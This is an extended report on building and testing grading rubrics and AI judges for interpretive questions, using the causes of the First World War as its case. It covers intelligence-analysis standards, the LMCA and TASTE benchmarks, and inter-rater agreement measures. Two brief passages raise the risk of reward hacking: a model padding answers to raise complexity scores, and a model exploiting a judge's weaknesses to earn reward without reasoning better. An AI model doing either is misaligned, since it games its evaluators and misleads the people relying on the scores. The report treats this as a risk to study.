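The standard on uncertainty separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for her judgement. It sets fixed terms for seven bands of probability, such as "unlikely" for 20 to 45 per cent and "likely" for 55 to 80 per cent. To avoid confusion, analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. They should also say where the uncertainty comes from, such as old information or a gap in the sources, and what would change it. The percentage bands work for a question like whether Bethmann Hollweg expected Russia to fight, and less well for the question of chief responsibility, but an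 answer to either can explain why it is uncertain.

ODNI defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument. An analyst has to state an assumption when her argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and she should explain what follows if it is wrong. In an answer about 1914, the most important assumption is usually the standard of responsibility. An answer might be based on the assumption that the government best able to stop the war bears the most responsibility. It should include that assumption and an explanation of how the verdict would change for a reader who gives more weight to the first decision to fight.

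Under the standard on alternatives, analysts should identify and assess other plausible hypotheses and name "indicators" that would make them more or less likely. *The Limits of Intuition*, a War on the Rocks article by Major James Kwoun of the Defense Intelligence Agency, summarises this as offering at least one plausible alternative for every major conclusion. A writer could meet that minimum with a weak alternative, so a rubric for 1914 should require the strongest rival interpretation, stated in terms its supporters would accept.

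In history, the counterpart of an indicator is evidence that would favour the rival reading. For instance, a document showing that Russia's leaders had decided on war before the ultimatum of 23 July would strengthen McMeekin's reading. Where the readings differ over standards, the criterion should also credit an answer that names a standard by which the rival would be the better reading.

An answer could meet these demands and still only list possibilities. The accuracy standard, under which analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments" to reduce the risk of being wrong, guards against that. Analysts should also state each judgement precisely enough for someone to check it later. Kwoun adds that his agency requires its analysts to write "likely" rather than "more likely", which gives no absolute probability.

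ODNI's graders apply the directive through a separate rating scale, which van Gelder's *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019) discusses. The scale rates accuracy as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned" instead of using the usual four grades. These levels describe how plainly a report commits itself and don't measure whether it was right. For 1914, a grader needs both an upper and a lower limit on commitment, because A commits to more than its argument supports. The criterion "Commits as far as the evidence allows" covers committing too much and committing too little, as long as the grader accepts a reasoned tie as a commitment.

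The rubric's author can use these standards to set four criteria that reward balance without rewarding evasion. The answer should state the strongest rival reading, say what would favour it, give reasons for the weight it puts on each reading, and commit as far as the evidence allows. An evasive writer can easily meet the first criterion by describing several views. But giving reasons for the weighting requires comparing the readings, and a writer who has compared them has little excuse for withholding a judgement.

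Some intelligence practices don't suit other interpretive work. According to Kwoun, the Defense Intelligence Agency has its analysts assess events, actions and behaviour rather than mental states or beliefs. A historian of July 1914 can hardly follow that rule, since responsibility for the war depends partly on what the leaders wanted and expected. Agencies use the standards to guide and train analysts as well as to grade their reports (National Intelligence University, 2024). Analysts therefore know what graders will look for and can adapt to it, much as a model adapts to the rubric that supplies its reward.

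### Describing the levels

Two graders may read "discusses alternatives well" differently, one expecting a full list and the other a ranking. The rubric's author should describe what earns full, partial and no marks. Psychologists who study political reasoning have a scale whose score descriptions distinguish listing views from relating them to each other.

Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992) explain the two components of integrative complexity in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*. *Differentiation* means seeing several dimensions of an issue or taking several perspectives on it. *Integration* means connecting them, for example by describing a trade-off or a synthesis. A writer must differentiate before she can integrate, and may do only the first. The companion chapter, *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* (1992), sets out the 1-to-7 scale. The examples below are invented.

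| Score | What the text does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes one view, with no differentiation | Germany wanted war and started it. |
| 3 | Takes at least two views but does not connect them | Berlin saw a chance to help an ally. St Petersburg saw a threat to Serbia. |
| 5 | Connects the views, for example by showing how causes interact | Vienna chose war with Serbia because Berlin's promise made the risk from Russia seem bearable, so neither decision explains the wider war alone. |
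| 7 | Uses a general principle to explain the connections and their limits | When allies promise support in advance, the government that takes the risk is not the only one that pays for it. Responsibility then spreads, as it would not if a power had acted alone. |

Texts score 2, 4 or 6 when the next step is implicit. On this scale, A scores 1, C scores 3, and B scores 5 if it explains how the readings relate to each other. So the scale separates B from C, which grading by coverage could not do.

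It also works on texts that weren't written to be scored. Since 1976, researchers have applied it to speeches, books and newspapers by picking paragraphs at random, removing anything that identifies the source and having others score them blind. Scorers qualify when they agree with an expert 85 per cent of the time, usually after a workshop of up to two weeks. They need training because the distinctions are subtle. For example, in a set of practice answers from the University of British Columbia (UBC), a passage scores 3 because it sets out two courses of action with their likely outcomes. If those had been the only possible outcomes, the scorer would have treated the passage as a plain statement of fact.

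Complex reasoning can still be inaccurate, however. UBC's *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research* says the measure looks at the structure of thought "while ignoring the contents". An answer could score 5 for a subtle account of how two causes interacted even if one of them never happened. In forecasting tournaments, the best forecasters tended to explain their forecasts in more complex terms, so complexity and accuracy may go together on average. But a particular complex answer can still be wrong, and some questions deserve a simple one. For example, an answer that carefully weighed the "small industrial accident" account of the Kyshtym explosion against the evidence would score higher on this measure than one that just said what happened.

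Suedfeld and colleagues report that scores rise somewhat with word count, sentence length and the use of long words. These features account for only a small part of the differences between texts, but a model trained on the scores might still learn to pad its answers. The researchers also report that in historical studies, the opinions in a text and the scorers' knowledge of the period may affect the scores. A rubric's author can borrow the wording of the levels, especially the distinction between listing views and connecting them, without using the total to measure quality.

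### Weights and blind spots

The weights express how much each failure matters. Gao and colleagues gave low weights to abilities that mainly test recall, such as defining a term, and higher ones to reasoning from evidence. They also deducted points for serious faults such as invented facts:

score = max(0, (points earned − penalties) / points available)

An answer that earns 9 of 20 points and incurs 3 penalty points scores 0.30. If the penalty for a fabricated document is large enough, an answer can't make up for it by being thorough elsewhere.

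Sensible weights can still produce misleading scores when criteria overlap. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that closely related criteria can count the same merit twice, and that weights fixed when the rubric is drafted may fail to distinguish between the answers a model actually writes. In a rubric for 1914, "considers other views", "is balanced" and "acknowledges complexity" would give C credit three times for the same paragraph.

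An author may also leave something out of a rubric because it never occurred to her. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, call such omissions "dimensional blind spots" and study them in rubrics written by language models. In one example, the task was to analyse the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A rubric from a single generic evaluator gave the highest weight to listing all the companies. It gave no credit for recognising that no single response could do that, so a superficial account of a few famous firms could pass.

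To fix this, they have the language model write criteria in five roles: user, subject expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, the model proposes roughly three to seven yes-or-no criteria and weights them from 1 to 3, and the method then pools them. For the NASDAQ request, the pooled rubric gave credit for admitting that the task was impractical and for proposing a narrower one. On three benchmarks that test whether a judge picks the better response, the method beat the strongest alternative by 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points.

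The method has limits for a question like the origins of the First World War. One model plays all five roles, so any assumption it makes in every role will remain in the rubric. Pooling removes only exact duplicates, so some of the remaining criteria may overlap or conflict. The five roles differ in what they want from an answer, but the most important blind spot here comes from the rubric author's own reading of the war. She would do better to ask three historians, one who follows Fischer, one Clark and one Mombauer, to propose criteria, and to keep those that all three accept.

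### A ten-point rubric for 1914

The rubric below puts three points on facts and evidence and seven on the argument.

| Criterion | Points | Full marks | Half marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2 | Dates, quotations and attributions are correct | The only errors are ones the argument does not need | The argument depends on an error, or there are almost no facts to check |
| Evidence | 1 | Discusses Vienna's decision for war, the blank cheque and Russia's mobilisation | Discusses one or two of these | Discusses none of these |
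| Standard of responsibility | 1 | States a standard and applies it to all the main powers | States a standard but applies it to only some of them | States no standard |
| Strongest rival | 1 | Gives the best argument for a reading it does not prefer, in terms its supporters would accept | Names such a reading without its best argument | Mentions no such reading |
| What would favour the rival | 1 | Names particular evidence, or another standard, that would strengthen it | Says only that new evidence might | Does not address this |
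| Reasons for the weighting | 3 | Compares the readings and explains why one is stronger or why they tie | Compares only some of the readings it discusses | Makes no comparison |
| Commitment | 1 | Reaches a judgement, or a reasoned tie, as firm as its reasons allow | Reaches a judgement that is firmer or weaker than its reasons allow | Reaches no judgement, or gives no reasons for it |

Suppose answer A argues only that Germany could have stopped the war by withdrawing the blank cheque. Answer B discusses all three pieces of evidence and uses the same standard as A, but applies it only to Berlin and Vienna. It gives the best case for each rival reading, compares all three readings and adds that new documents might change its ranking. Answer C gives the evidence and the best argument for each reading, then calls the readings equal.

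| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Evidence (1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard of responsibility (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Strongest rival (1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| What would favour the rival (1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reasons for the weighting (3) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Commitment (1) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (10) | 3.5 | 9 | 4 |

B wins easily because of its careful argument, not its choice of Germany. The fourth answer from the earlier comparison would also get 9, since it argues as carefully as B but favors the joint responsibility of Vienna and Berlin. The half point between A and C means little, because if the author moved one point from the weighting criterion to commitment, they would tie at 4 and B would still have 9.

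If the author finds the weighting criterion slow to mark, she might replace it with "identifies the main cause as Germany's support for Austria-Hungary", also worth three points. Anyone can mark the new criterion in seconds, and two graders will usually agree on it. But A's total rises from 3.5 to 6.5, while C stays at 4. The fourth answer falls from 9 to 6 and now scores below A, although its argument has not changed.

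B's mark depends on how the grader reads the word "identifies". If she accepts a probability of 50 per cent, B keeps its 9. If she expects a flat statement, B also drops to 6, and the answer that expresses no doubt scores higher than the two that weigh the evidence.

### Testing the draft on real answers

A rubric writer may not see how a criterion works in practice until she grades some answers with it. For most tasks, the historians who worked with Gao and colleagues drafted criteria and then revised them against real model outputs, because the early versions were too coarse.

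In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to see answers before writing a rubric. They had GPT-4o choose the better of two responses, with and without rubrics it wrote itself. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on two benchmarks: JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and PPE, which records people's preferences between chatbot responses.

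| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Refined by the researchers' method | 73.3 | 73.7 |

On both JudgeBench and PPE, grading with a rubric written from the question alone was worse than grading with no rubric. Adding sample responses made the results better than with no rubric on JudgeBench, but still slightly worse on PPE. The full method starts with eight sample responses and splits any criterion that more than two of them meet into narrower ones. It then removes overlapping criteria and gives correlated ones less weight. Neither benchmark focuses on interpretive questions, so the size of the gains may not carry over to essays on 1914, but writing a rubric without seeing any responses is probably a risk there too.

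Two of the steps need care on an interpretive question. A, B and C all get full marks for facts, so a rule based only on differences between answers would treat that criterion as too broad. The rubric's author should keep it anyway, because other answers will contain errors. The method also discards any criterion that scores a weaker model's responses above a stronger model's. If the stronger model writes confident, one-sided essays like A, this filter could discard the criterion that penalizes them.

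For a question like the one about 1914, the author can also test the rubric by having a historian rewrite a good answer to defend another reading with equal care, then marking both. Under the original rubric, B and the fourth answer both get 9. Under the version that names Germany, their marks can differ by three points, so she can see which criterion to rewrite. She should also mark a deliberately empty answer, such as "historians disagree, and there are many perspectives". Without the words "almost no facts to check" in the first row of the rubric, that answer would earn two points for making no factual mistakes.

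## Grading the arguments when the conclusion cannot be checked

The ten-point rubric for 1914 gives one point for the best argument for a rival reading and three for the reasons behind the weighting. A historian who marks these criteria has to decide how good an argument is. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) think that people who disagree about a philosophical conclusion can often agree on how good an argument for or against it is. If so, the historian's marks often need not depend on whom she blames for the war.

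They are interested in what they call *conceptual* questions. Nobody can realistically look up the true answer, and there is no accepted method for settling these questions, but people can make progress on them by arguing. Their main examples come from philosophy, including ethics and free will. Once historians have read the documents, the question of who was chiefly responsible for the war also fits this description.

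Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. Bob could object that it clashes with strong intuitions about particular cases, such as whether to kill one person to save five. He could also object that its sums break down if the universe contains an infinite amount of good. Even if Alice and Bob never agree about utilitarianism, they can agree that the objection from intuition challenges a more central part of the view and that the objection from infinity is harder to dispute. They can also agree that the infinity objection hardly matters if Alice limited her claim to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues conclude that arguments are easier to judge alongside the claims they answer, and sometimes one dimension at a time.

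They find this hard to justify in theory. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides usually accept many of the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach the arguments. This is some evidence, but their ratings are better evidence, because people can agree that an argument is important without agreeing on how much damage it does.

### How experts rate a critique in LMCA

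The dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains position texts, which argue for something, and critiques, which attack them. Experts rate each critique. An AI judge then rates the same critiques, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts' ratings.

The 2025 paper covers 951 critiques of 442 positions on topics such as decision theory, ethics, politics and the risks of AI. The team took the positions from sources including books, blogs and students' coursework, and language models wrote about half the critiques. The team deliberately added some critiques on which the best AI judges disagreed. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) describes a larger release, with 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. Most of the team works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and collaborates with the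 AI company Anthropic.

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Higher scores are better on all of them except dead weight, where lower scores are better, and single issue, which describes the critique without rating its quality.

| Dimension | What the rater judges |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would lose if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
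| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality and strength have a numerical meaning. Suppose someone's position is that X and Y are independent and each 50 per cent likely, and that either would make Z true. Z is then 75 per cent likely. Refuting X would lower that to 50 per cent, a fall of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 1/2. Their product, 1/6, is the fraction by which the probability of Z falls, from 75 to 62.5 per cent. The product therefore measures how far the critique refutes the whole position.

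Raters also need the product because they often can't tell whether centrality or strength should be low. For example, a critique might say that a voting system fails an extremely important test, when the test doesn't matter much. One rater takes the target to be the merit of the system and gives a centrality of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1. Another takes the target to be the claim that the system passes the test and gives a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 0.9. They agree about the critique, and both products are 0.09. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare only the products, both between raters and between raters and models.

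Under the rules, a critique worded as "X is wrong" gets the same strength score as one worded as "X may not hold" if both give the same reasons. A generic complaint that a position fails to justify its claims should normally score zero, as should an appeal to authority. For example, "Most historians disagree with Clark" would score zero as a critique of Clark, although a grader who measures how far an answer is from a panel's view relies on that information.

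For the overall rating, raters start from the product and adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. A perfect refutation might get only 0.5 if the surrounding prose is confused and inaccurate.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

In one position text, the author claims to derive a moral conclusion (an "ought") from purely factual premises (an "is"). Whether this can be done is an old philosophical question. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The author counts both premises as factual, since the first is about what Aunt Dahlia believes and the second is about whether her beliefs are true.

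One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because a person can accept that Aunt Dahlia holds the belief and still think she is wrong about Bertie. Another critique is aimed at the second premise, that everything she believes is true. This premise implies the moral claim that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do.

Three experts rated both critiques. The table gives their ratings in the order Oesterheld, Cooper, Nguyen, with a single figure where all three agreed. It also shows how Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the first critique.

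| Dimension | Critique of the first premise: experts | Critique of the first premise: Opus 4 | Critique of the second premise: experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
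| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

The two critiques open with the same sentence and are worded with equal confidence, so a judge has to follow the logic to tell them apart. The experts did this without having to agree on whether an "ought" can ever follow from an "is". A philosopher who thinks a better argument could derive an "ought" from an "is" could give the same ratings.

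Opus 4 identified the first premise as a description of a belief, but still accepted the objection and called the error a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues regard this as a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict after little reasoning. Showing models some examples first led to more thorough reasoning and prevented some of these failures.

### Scoring the judge against the experts

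The paper uses two formulas to turn such comparisons into a score, and for both a lower figure is better. One looks only at the order in which a judge ranks critiques of the same position. If an expert gives two critiques overall ratings h₁ and h₂, and h₁ is higher, then

ranking error = 0 if the judge agrees on the order, h₁ − h₂ if it reverses the order, and (h₁ − h₂)/2 if it ties them

The scorer averages the ranking penalty over the pairs for each position, then over positions. Reversing two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds a penalty of only 0.02. Reversing the two Aunt Dahlia critiques, which Cooper rated 1 and 0, adds the maximum penalty of 1. But a judge that gave them 0.95 and 0.90 would have no ranking error, even though it rated the bad one far too high.

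The other formula catches that mistake because it compares the ratings themselves. Writing Δ for the gap between the judge's rating and the expert's,

rating error = 0.5 × Δoverall + 0.2 × Δ(strength × centrality) + 0.1 × Δclarity + 0.1 × Δcorrectness + 0.05 × Δdead weight + 0.05 × Δsingle issue

If the expert's clarity rating is below 0.5, the scorer uses only the clarity and overall gaps, at half weight each, because an expert who can't understand a critique can't judge its strength well. Measured against Cooper's ratings, Opus 4's error on the first Aunt Dahlia critique is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.73 out of a possible 1.

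Cooper and colleagues avoided the more familiar mean squared error because it rewards judges for hedging. Suppose every expert rating is 0 or 1, and a judge that also answers 0 or 1 gets four out of five right. Its mean squared error is 0.20. If it answered 0.17 and 0.83 instead, the error would fall to 0.16, although its judgement would be no better. In practice, only a few of the leading models beat the trivial strategy of giving every critique the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3.

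The score now in use is simpler. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, it is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together in a straight line. A model gains nothing by hedging, because squeezing all its ratings towards the middle leaves the correlation unchanged. Adding the same amount to every rating also leaves it unchanged, so a uniformly lenient judge can score as well as an accurate one.

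### How far the experts agree

Raters agree with each other more closely than models agree with them. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's ratings had an average error of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings, using the second formula. GPT-5, the best model in the paper, had an average error of 0.208.

Four experts independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more rated some of them. They then met for seven or eight hours to discuss their differences, with instructions to change a rating only for reasons related to the critique itself. The raters' errors against the final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's error was 0.169. The final average includes the raters' own revised ratings, which makes their errors look somewhat smaller.

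The raters ended up agreeing closely on how strong a critique was, even when they held opposite views on its conclusion. Most of their large disagreements came from reading a text differently or expecting different amounts of detail, and only three remained large at the end. One was over a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't reduce a person's freedom because only other people's interference can. The critique is that someone born without legs seems as unfree as someone whose legs the government removed at birth. The experts rated its strength at 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83, depending on how compelling they found the comparison. Rating an argument that mostly appeals to intuition is close to rating its conclusion.

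Because the experts' ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would score about 85 rather than 100. The 2025 paper reports ranking errors of 0.080 for GPT-5, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.173 for random ratings. Turning on the models' extended reasoning made little difference, perhaps because developers train it mainly on mathematics and code.

Models have improved since. By 10 August 2026 the best score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index was 73.6, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index, and a test of reasoning about decision theory and a consistency test called ACCoRD make up 20 per cent each. The index's estimated ceiling is about 91. Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, because it would need that score to reach 73.6 even with full marks on the other two tests. Cooper and colleagues put the best LMCA scores well below that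 test's estimated ceiling of 85, and expect models to start approaching it in about August 2027.

### Training a judge on the ratings

Expert ratings might improve a judge as well as test it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. The researchers asked it for a single digit from 0 to 9 and averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. They then trained it to match the experts' ratings, penalizing large errors more than small ones. The experts only have to rate critiques, which is much faster than explaining their ratings.

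The team split the critiques into training and test sets in five ways, and the ranking error on the test set fell every time. A few hundred rated critiques were enough to close about half the gap between Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, Qwen rated 29 per cent of them 0.9 or higher, along with 10 per cent of 42 equally bad critiques written by people. After training, it rated none in either group that highly.

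Something other than better reasoning could explain that result. Both figures would also fall to zero if the judge never rated anything above 0.8. Or the judge might have learned to mark down anything that sounds like a language model, since model-written critiques in LMCA are disproportionately weak. The original 29 per cent may also be unusually high, because the dataset's makers used other AI judges to select model-written critiques, including some that those judges overrated.

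To test the influence of style, the researchers reworded the critiques and also translated them into Mandarin. The trained judge kept its advantage on the reworded critiques, so it can't have relied only on memorised phrasing. It could still rely on features that survive rewording, such as a critique's length or number of objections. The results were weaker at first on the translations, where the trained judge did worse than the untrained judge on two of the five splits. On one split, the ranking error on the Mandarin critiques was 0.098 before training, 0.084 after standard training and 0.055 after longer training.

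A harder test would pair critiques that match in style but differ in logic. The Aunt Dahlia critiques are nearly such a pair, and a historian could create more by breaking one step in a sound critique of an answer about 1914. The researchers hope to use such judges as reward models, but they expect reward hacking to be a major problem. A model could earn a high reward by exploiting the judge's weaknesses without reasoning any better.

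### Judging a whole proposal

Rating a critique is a narrow task, because the position text determines what the critique has to undermine. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested the broader judgement of which of two AI safety research proposals is better overall. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten AI safety researchers, four per question, scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

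When a researcher preferred one proposal to another, colleagues initially shared that preference 53 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. For the benchmark, they also required the scores to differ by at least two points and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an experienced researcher would pick the preferred proposal in 77 per cent of these pairs.

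The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked it in 60 per cent of pairs, and the lowest-scoring model did so in about 41 per cent. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 19 runs out of 20, so small differences between models mean little. Every model except Fable, including the newer Claude Opus 5, scored within that range. Nothing in these results suggests that a model could replace the researchers.

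The researchers' disagreements suggest why the task is so hard. In transcripts of their discussions, 23 per cent of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. Another 21 per cent came from weighing a proposal's importance, feasibility and novelty differently. LMCA's raters have a rule for combining centrality and strength, but there is no agreed rule for weighing novelty against feasibility, so "better proposal" is open to interpretation in much the same way as "chiefly responsible".

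Models also had their own weakness of giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same question.

The two benchmarks also use different material. One model wrote all the proposals in TASTE, and the team filtered them for quality, so a judge can't do well by recognizing polished human prose or rejecting obviously bad texts. Both strategies may help on LMCA. Some of the apparent difference in difficulty may come from how the texts were selected. The scores also can't be compared directly, because one is a correlation and the other is a percentage of correct choices.

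A reader of the LessWrong post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable had enough time or information. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable wrote little and couldn't search the web. More effort seems to help Fable, which scored 48 per cent on its lowest effort setting and 60 per cent on its highest. LMCA's raters spend a similar amount of time, 5 to 15 minutes, judging a short position and critique, which is a much smaller task than judging a proposal.

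Models do far better when an experiment can settle the matter. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design a series of experiments on a fixed research problem and scored the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing power. Choosing the next experiment is a different skill from judging a proposal on paper. The model also gets each experiment's result before planning the next one, while a judge of proposals or of essays on 1914 gets no such correction.

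Anthropic says it looked for cases where people agree, because the right answer is unclear when they disagree. That makes sense for a benchmark with one preferred choice per pair. But the same filter, applied to essays on 1914, could remove the pairs on which followers of Fischer and Clark differ, where a grader most needs to know whether a judge is fair.

### One rater, one argument at a time

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in LMCA's August release, and most of them have no other rater. For those, the "experts' average" is her rating alone, so a high score shows that a model can predict what she thinks. Checks by colleagues show that her ratings are not unusual within her team, but the team members work on similar questions and may share assumptions about what makes an argument good. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results.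 An evaluator grading arguments about 1914 would want historians with rival readings to rate the same critiques before trusting any one of them to rate the rest.

Style could also influence the human ratings. The raters don't see who wrote a critique, but they can often tell when a language model did. The long critiques that the team wrote are almost always strong, so a model could do well on LMCA partly by recognising the team's prose. The rewording test addresses this for the trained judge, but not for the human raters.

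A more basic difficulty is that an essay can contain good arguments and still be a poor assessment overall. Cooper and colleagues hold that judging arguments helps people reach conclusions, and they note that people normally argue for that purpose. This shows that people rely on arguments, but it doesn't show that a grader can judge a whole essay by rating each argument separately.

Suppose a grader treats Answer A as a position text whose argument is that Germany was chiefly responsible for the war because it could have stopped it by withdrawing the blank cheque. An essay responding to A contains two critiques. The first is that Vienna could also have stopped the war, by not attacking Serbia, and the second is that Austria-Hungary had the final say over its own declaration of war. Each has a product of strength and centrality of 0.5. If they were independent, a reader who began by fully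 accepting A's argument would keep 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter, of her confidence. But they make almost the same point, so she should keep nearly half, a difference that rating each critique separately would not show.

Omissions cause a similar problem. An essay could contain excellent critiques of the readings that follow Fischer and Mombauer but no criticism of Clark's. Every critique would earn a high rating, yet the reader would get a lopsided view of the dispute. A grader can use LMCA's dimensions to mark the individual arguments in an essay, but she still needs the rubric's three points for comparing the readings.

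## Measuring disagreement between human raters

Historians who mark the same essay on 1914 with the same rubric will often give it different marks. One of them may have overlooked a paragraph, or they may have different views of what makes a government responsible for a war. The usual statistics measure how much raters disagree but don't show which of these is the cause, so an evaluator also has to find out who disagrees with whom, and why.

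### Four measures of agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of answers to which two raters give the same grade. It can be high even when their judgements have little in common. Suppose two historians decide whether each of 20 answers earns the rubric's point for stating the strongest rival reading. Both say yes to 14 answers and no to two. They disagree on the other four, with each saying yes to two. They therefore agree on 80 per cent of the answers. But each says yes 80 per cent of the time, so they would agree on about 68 per cent even if they graded at random at that rate (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

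*Cohen's kappa* corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two historians, kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa compares two raters. *Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number and allows for missing grades:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

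The expected disagreement is the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the grades among the answers. With numerical marks, alpha can also treat a gap of one mark as less serious than a gap of five. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used alpha for 631 responses by German students, which two to five people had rated on 103 criteria.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is designed for numerical marks. It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the answers:

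ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance from raters' severity + leftover variance)

An evaluator can calculate the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for one rater's marks or for the average of several raters' marks, and the ICC for the average is always higher. On a common scale, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, 0.40 to 0.59 is fair, 0.60 to 0.74 is good and anything higher is excellent. These labels need care because the ICC falls when the answers are similar in quality, even if the raters are no less careful. Baumartz and colleagues cite research that warns against fixed thresholds for alpha too, especially with inexperienced raters.

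### Two camps in one table

In the invented table below, four historians decide whether six answers give good reasons for the weight they put on each reading. Historians W and X follow Fischer, and Y and Z follow Clark.

| Answer | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 (prefers Germany) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 (prefers shared responsibility) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
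| 5 | No | No | No | No |
| 6 | No | No | No | No |

Four historians make six pairs, so six answers give 36 comparisons. All the pairs agree on answers 1, 2, 5 and 6, and four of the six pairs disagree on each of answers 3 and 4. The observed disagreement is therefore 8/36, or 0.222. Half of the 24 grades are yes, so for any grade drawn at random, 12 of the remaining 23 are the opposite. This makes the expected disagreement 12/23, or 0.522. Alpha is 1 − 0.222/0.522, or about 0.57.

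Suppose that W and Y had said yes to answer 4, and X and Z had said no. There would be no consistent camps, but alpha would still be 0.57 and the percentage agreement would still be 78. Both measures depend on how many historians gave each grade, not on which historians gave it. The average of the six kappas is not much help either. It is 0.56 in the original table, although kappa is 1 within each camp and 0.33 between historians from different camps.

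The ICC can be the most misleading of the four measures. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the ICC is 0.60 for a single historian and 0.86 for the average of all four, which is excellent on the common scale. Yet answers 3 and 4 both average 0.5 because the historians split evenly on each. An evaluator who sees only the averages would mistake this disagreement for agreement that both answers were mediocre.

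### Fifteen raters and 64 reports

In a University of Melbourne experiment published in 2019, fifteen people tested the rating scale that American intelligence agencies use with ICD 203. All had completed or were studying for a research degree, mostly in the humanities, and had marked essays before. They graded 64 reports on four made-up intelligence problems, each with all the information needed to solve it. The researchers left out the criterion about changes from earlier judgements because there were no earlier reports to compare with.

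The raters trained for two hours, grading sample reports and discussing them until they agreed on how to apply the criteria. They then graded for four days without discussing the reports. Despite the training, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for one rater's total score was 0.366, which is poor. Averaging scores raised it to 0.608 for three raters, 0.768 for six and 0.897 for all fifteen.

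The *Spearman-Brown formula* predicts this kind of improvement. If r is the reliability of one rater, then for k raters

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Raters averaged | Predicted from 0.366 | Found in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.498 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.608 |
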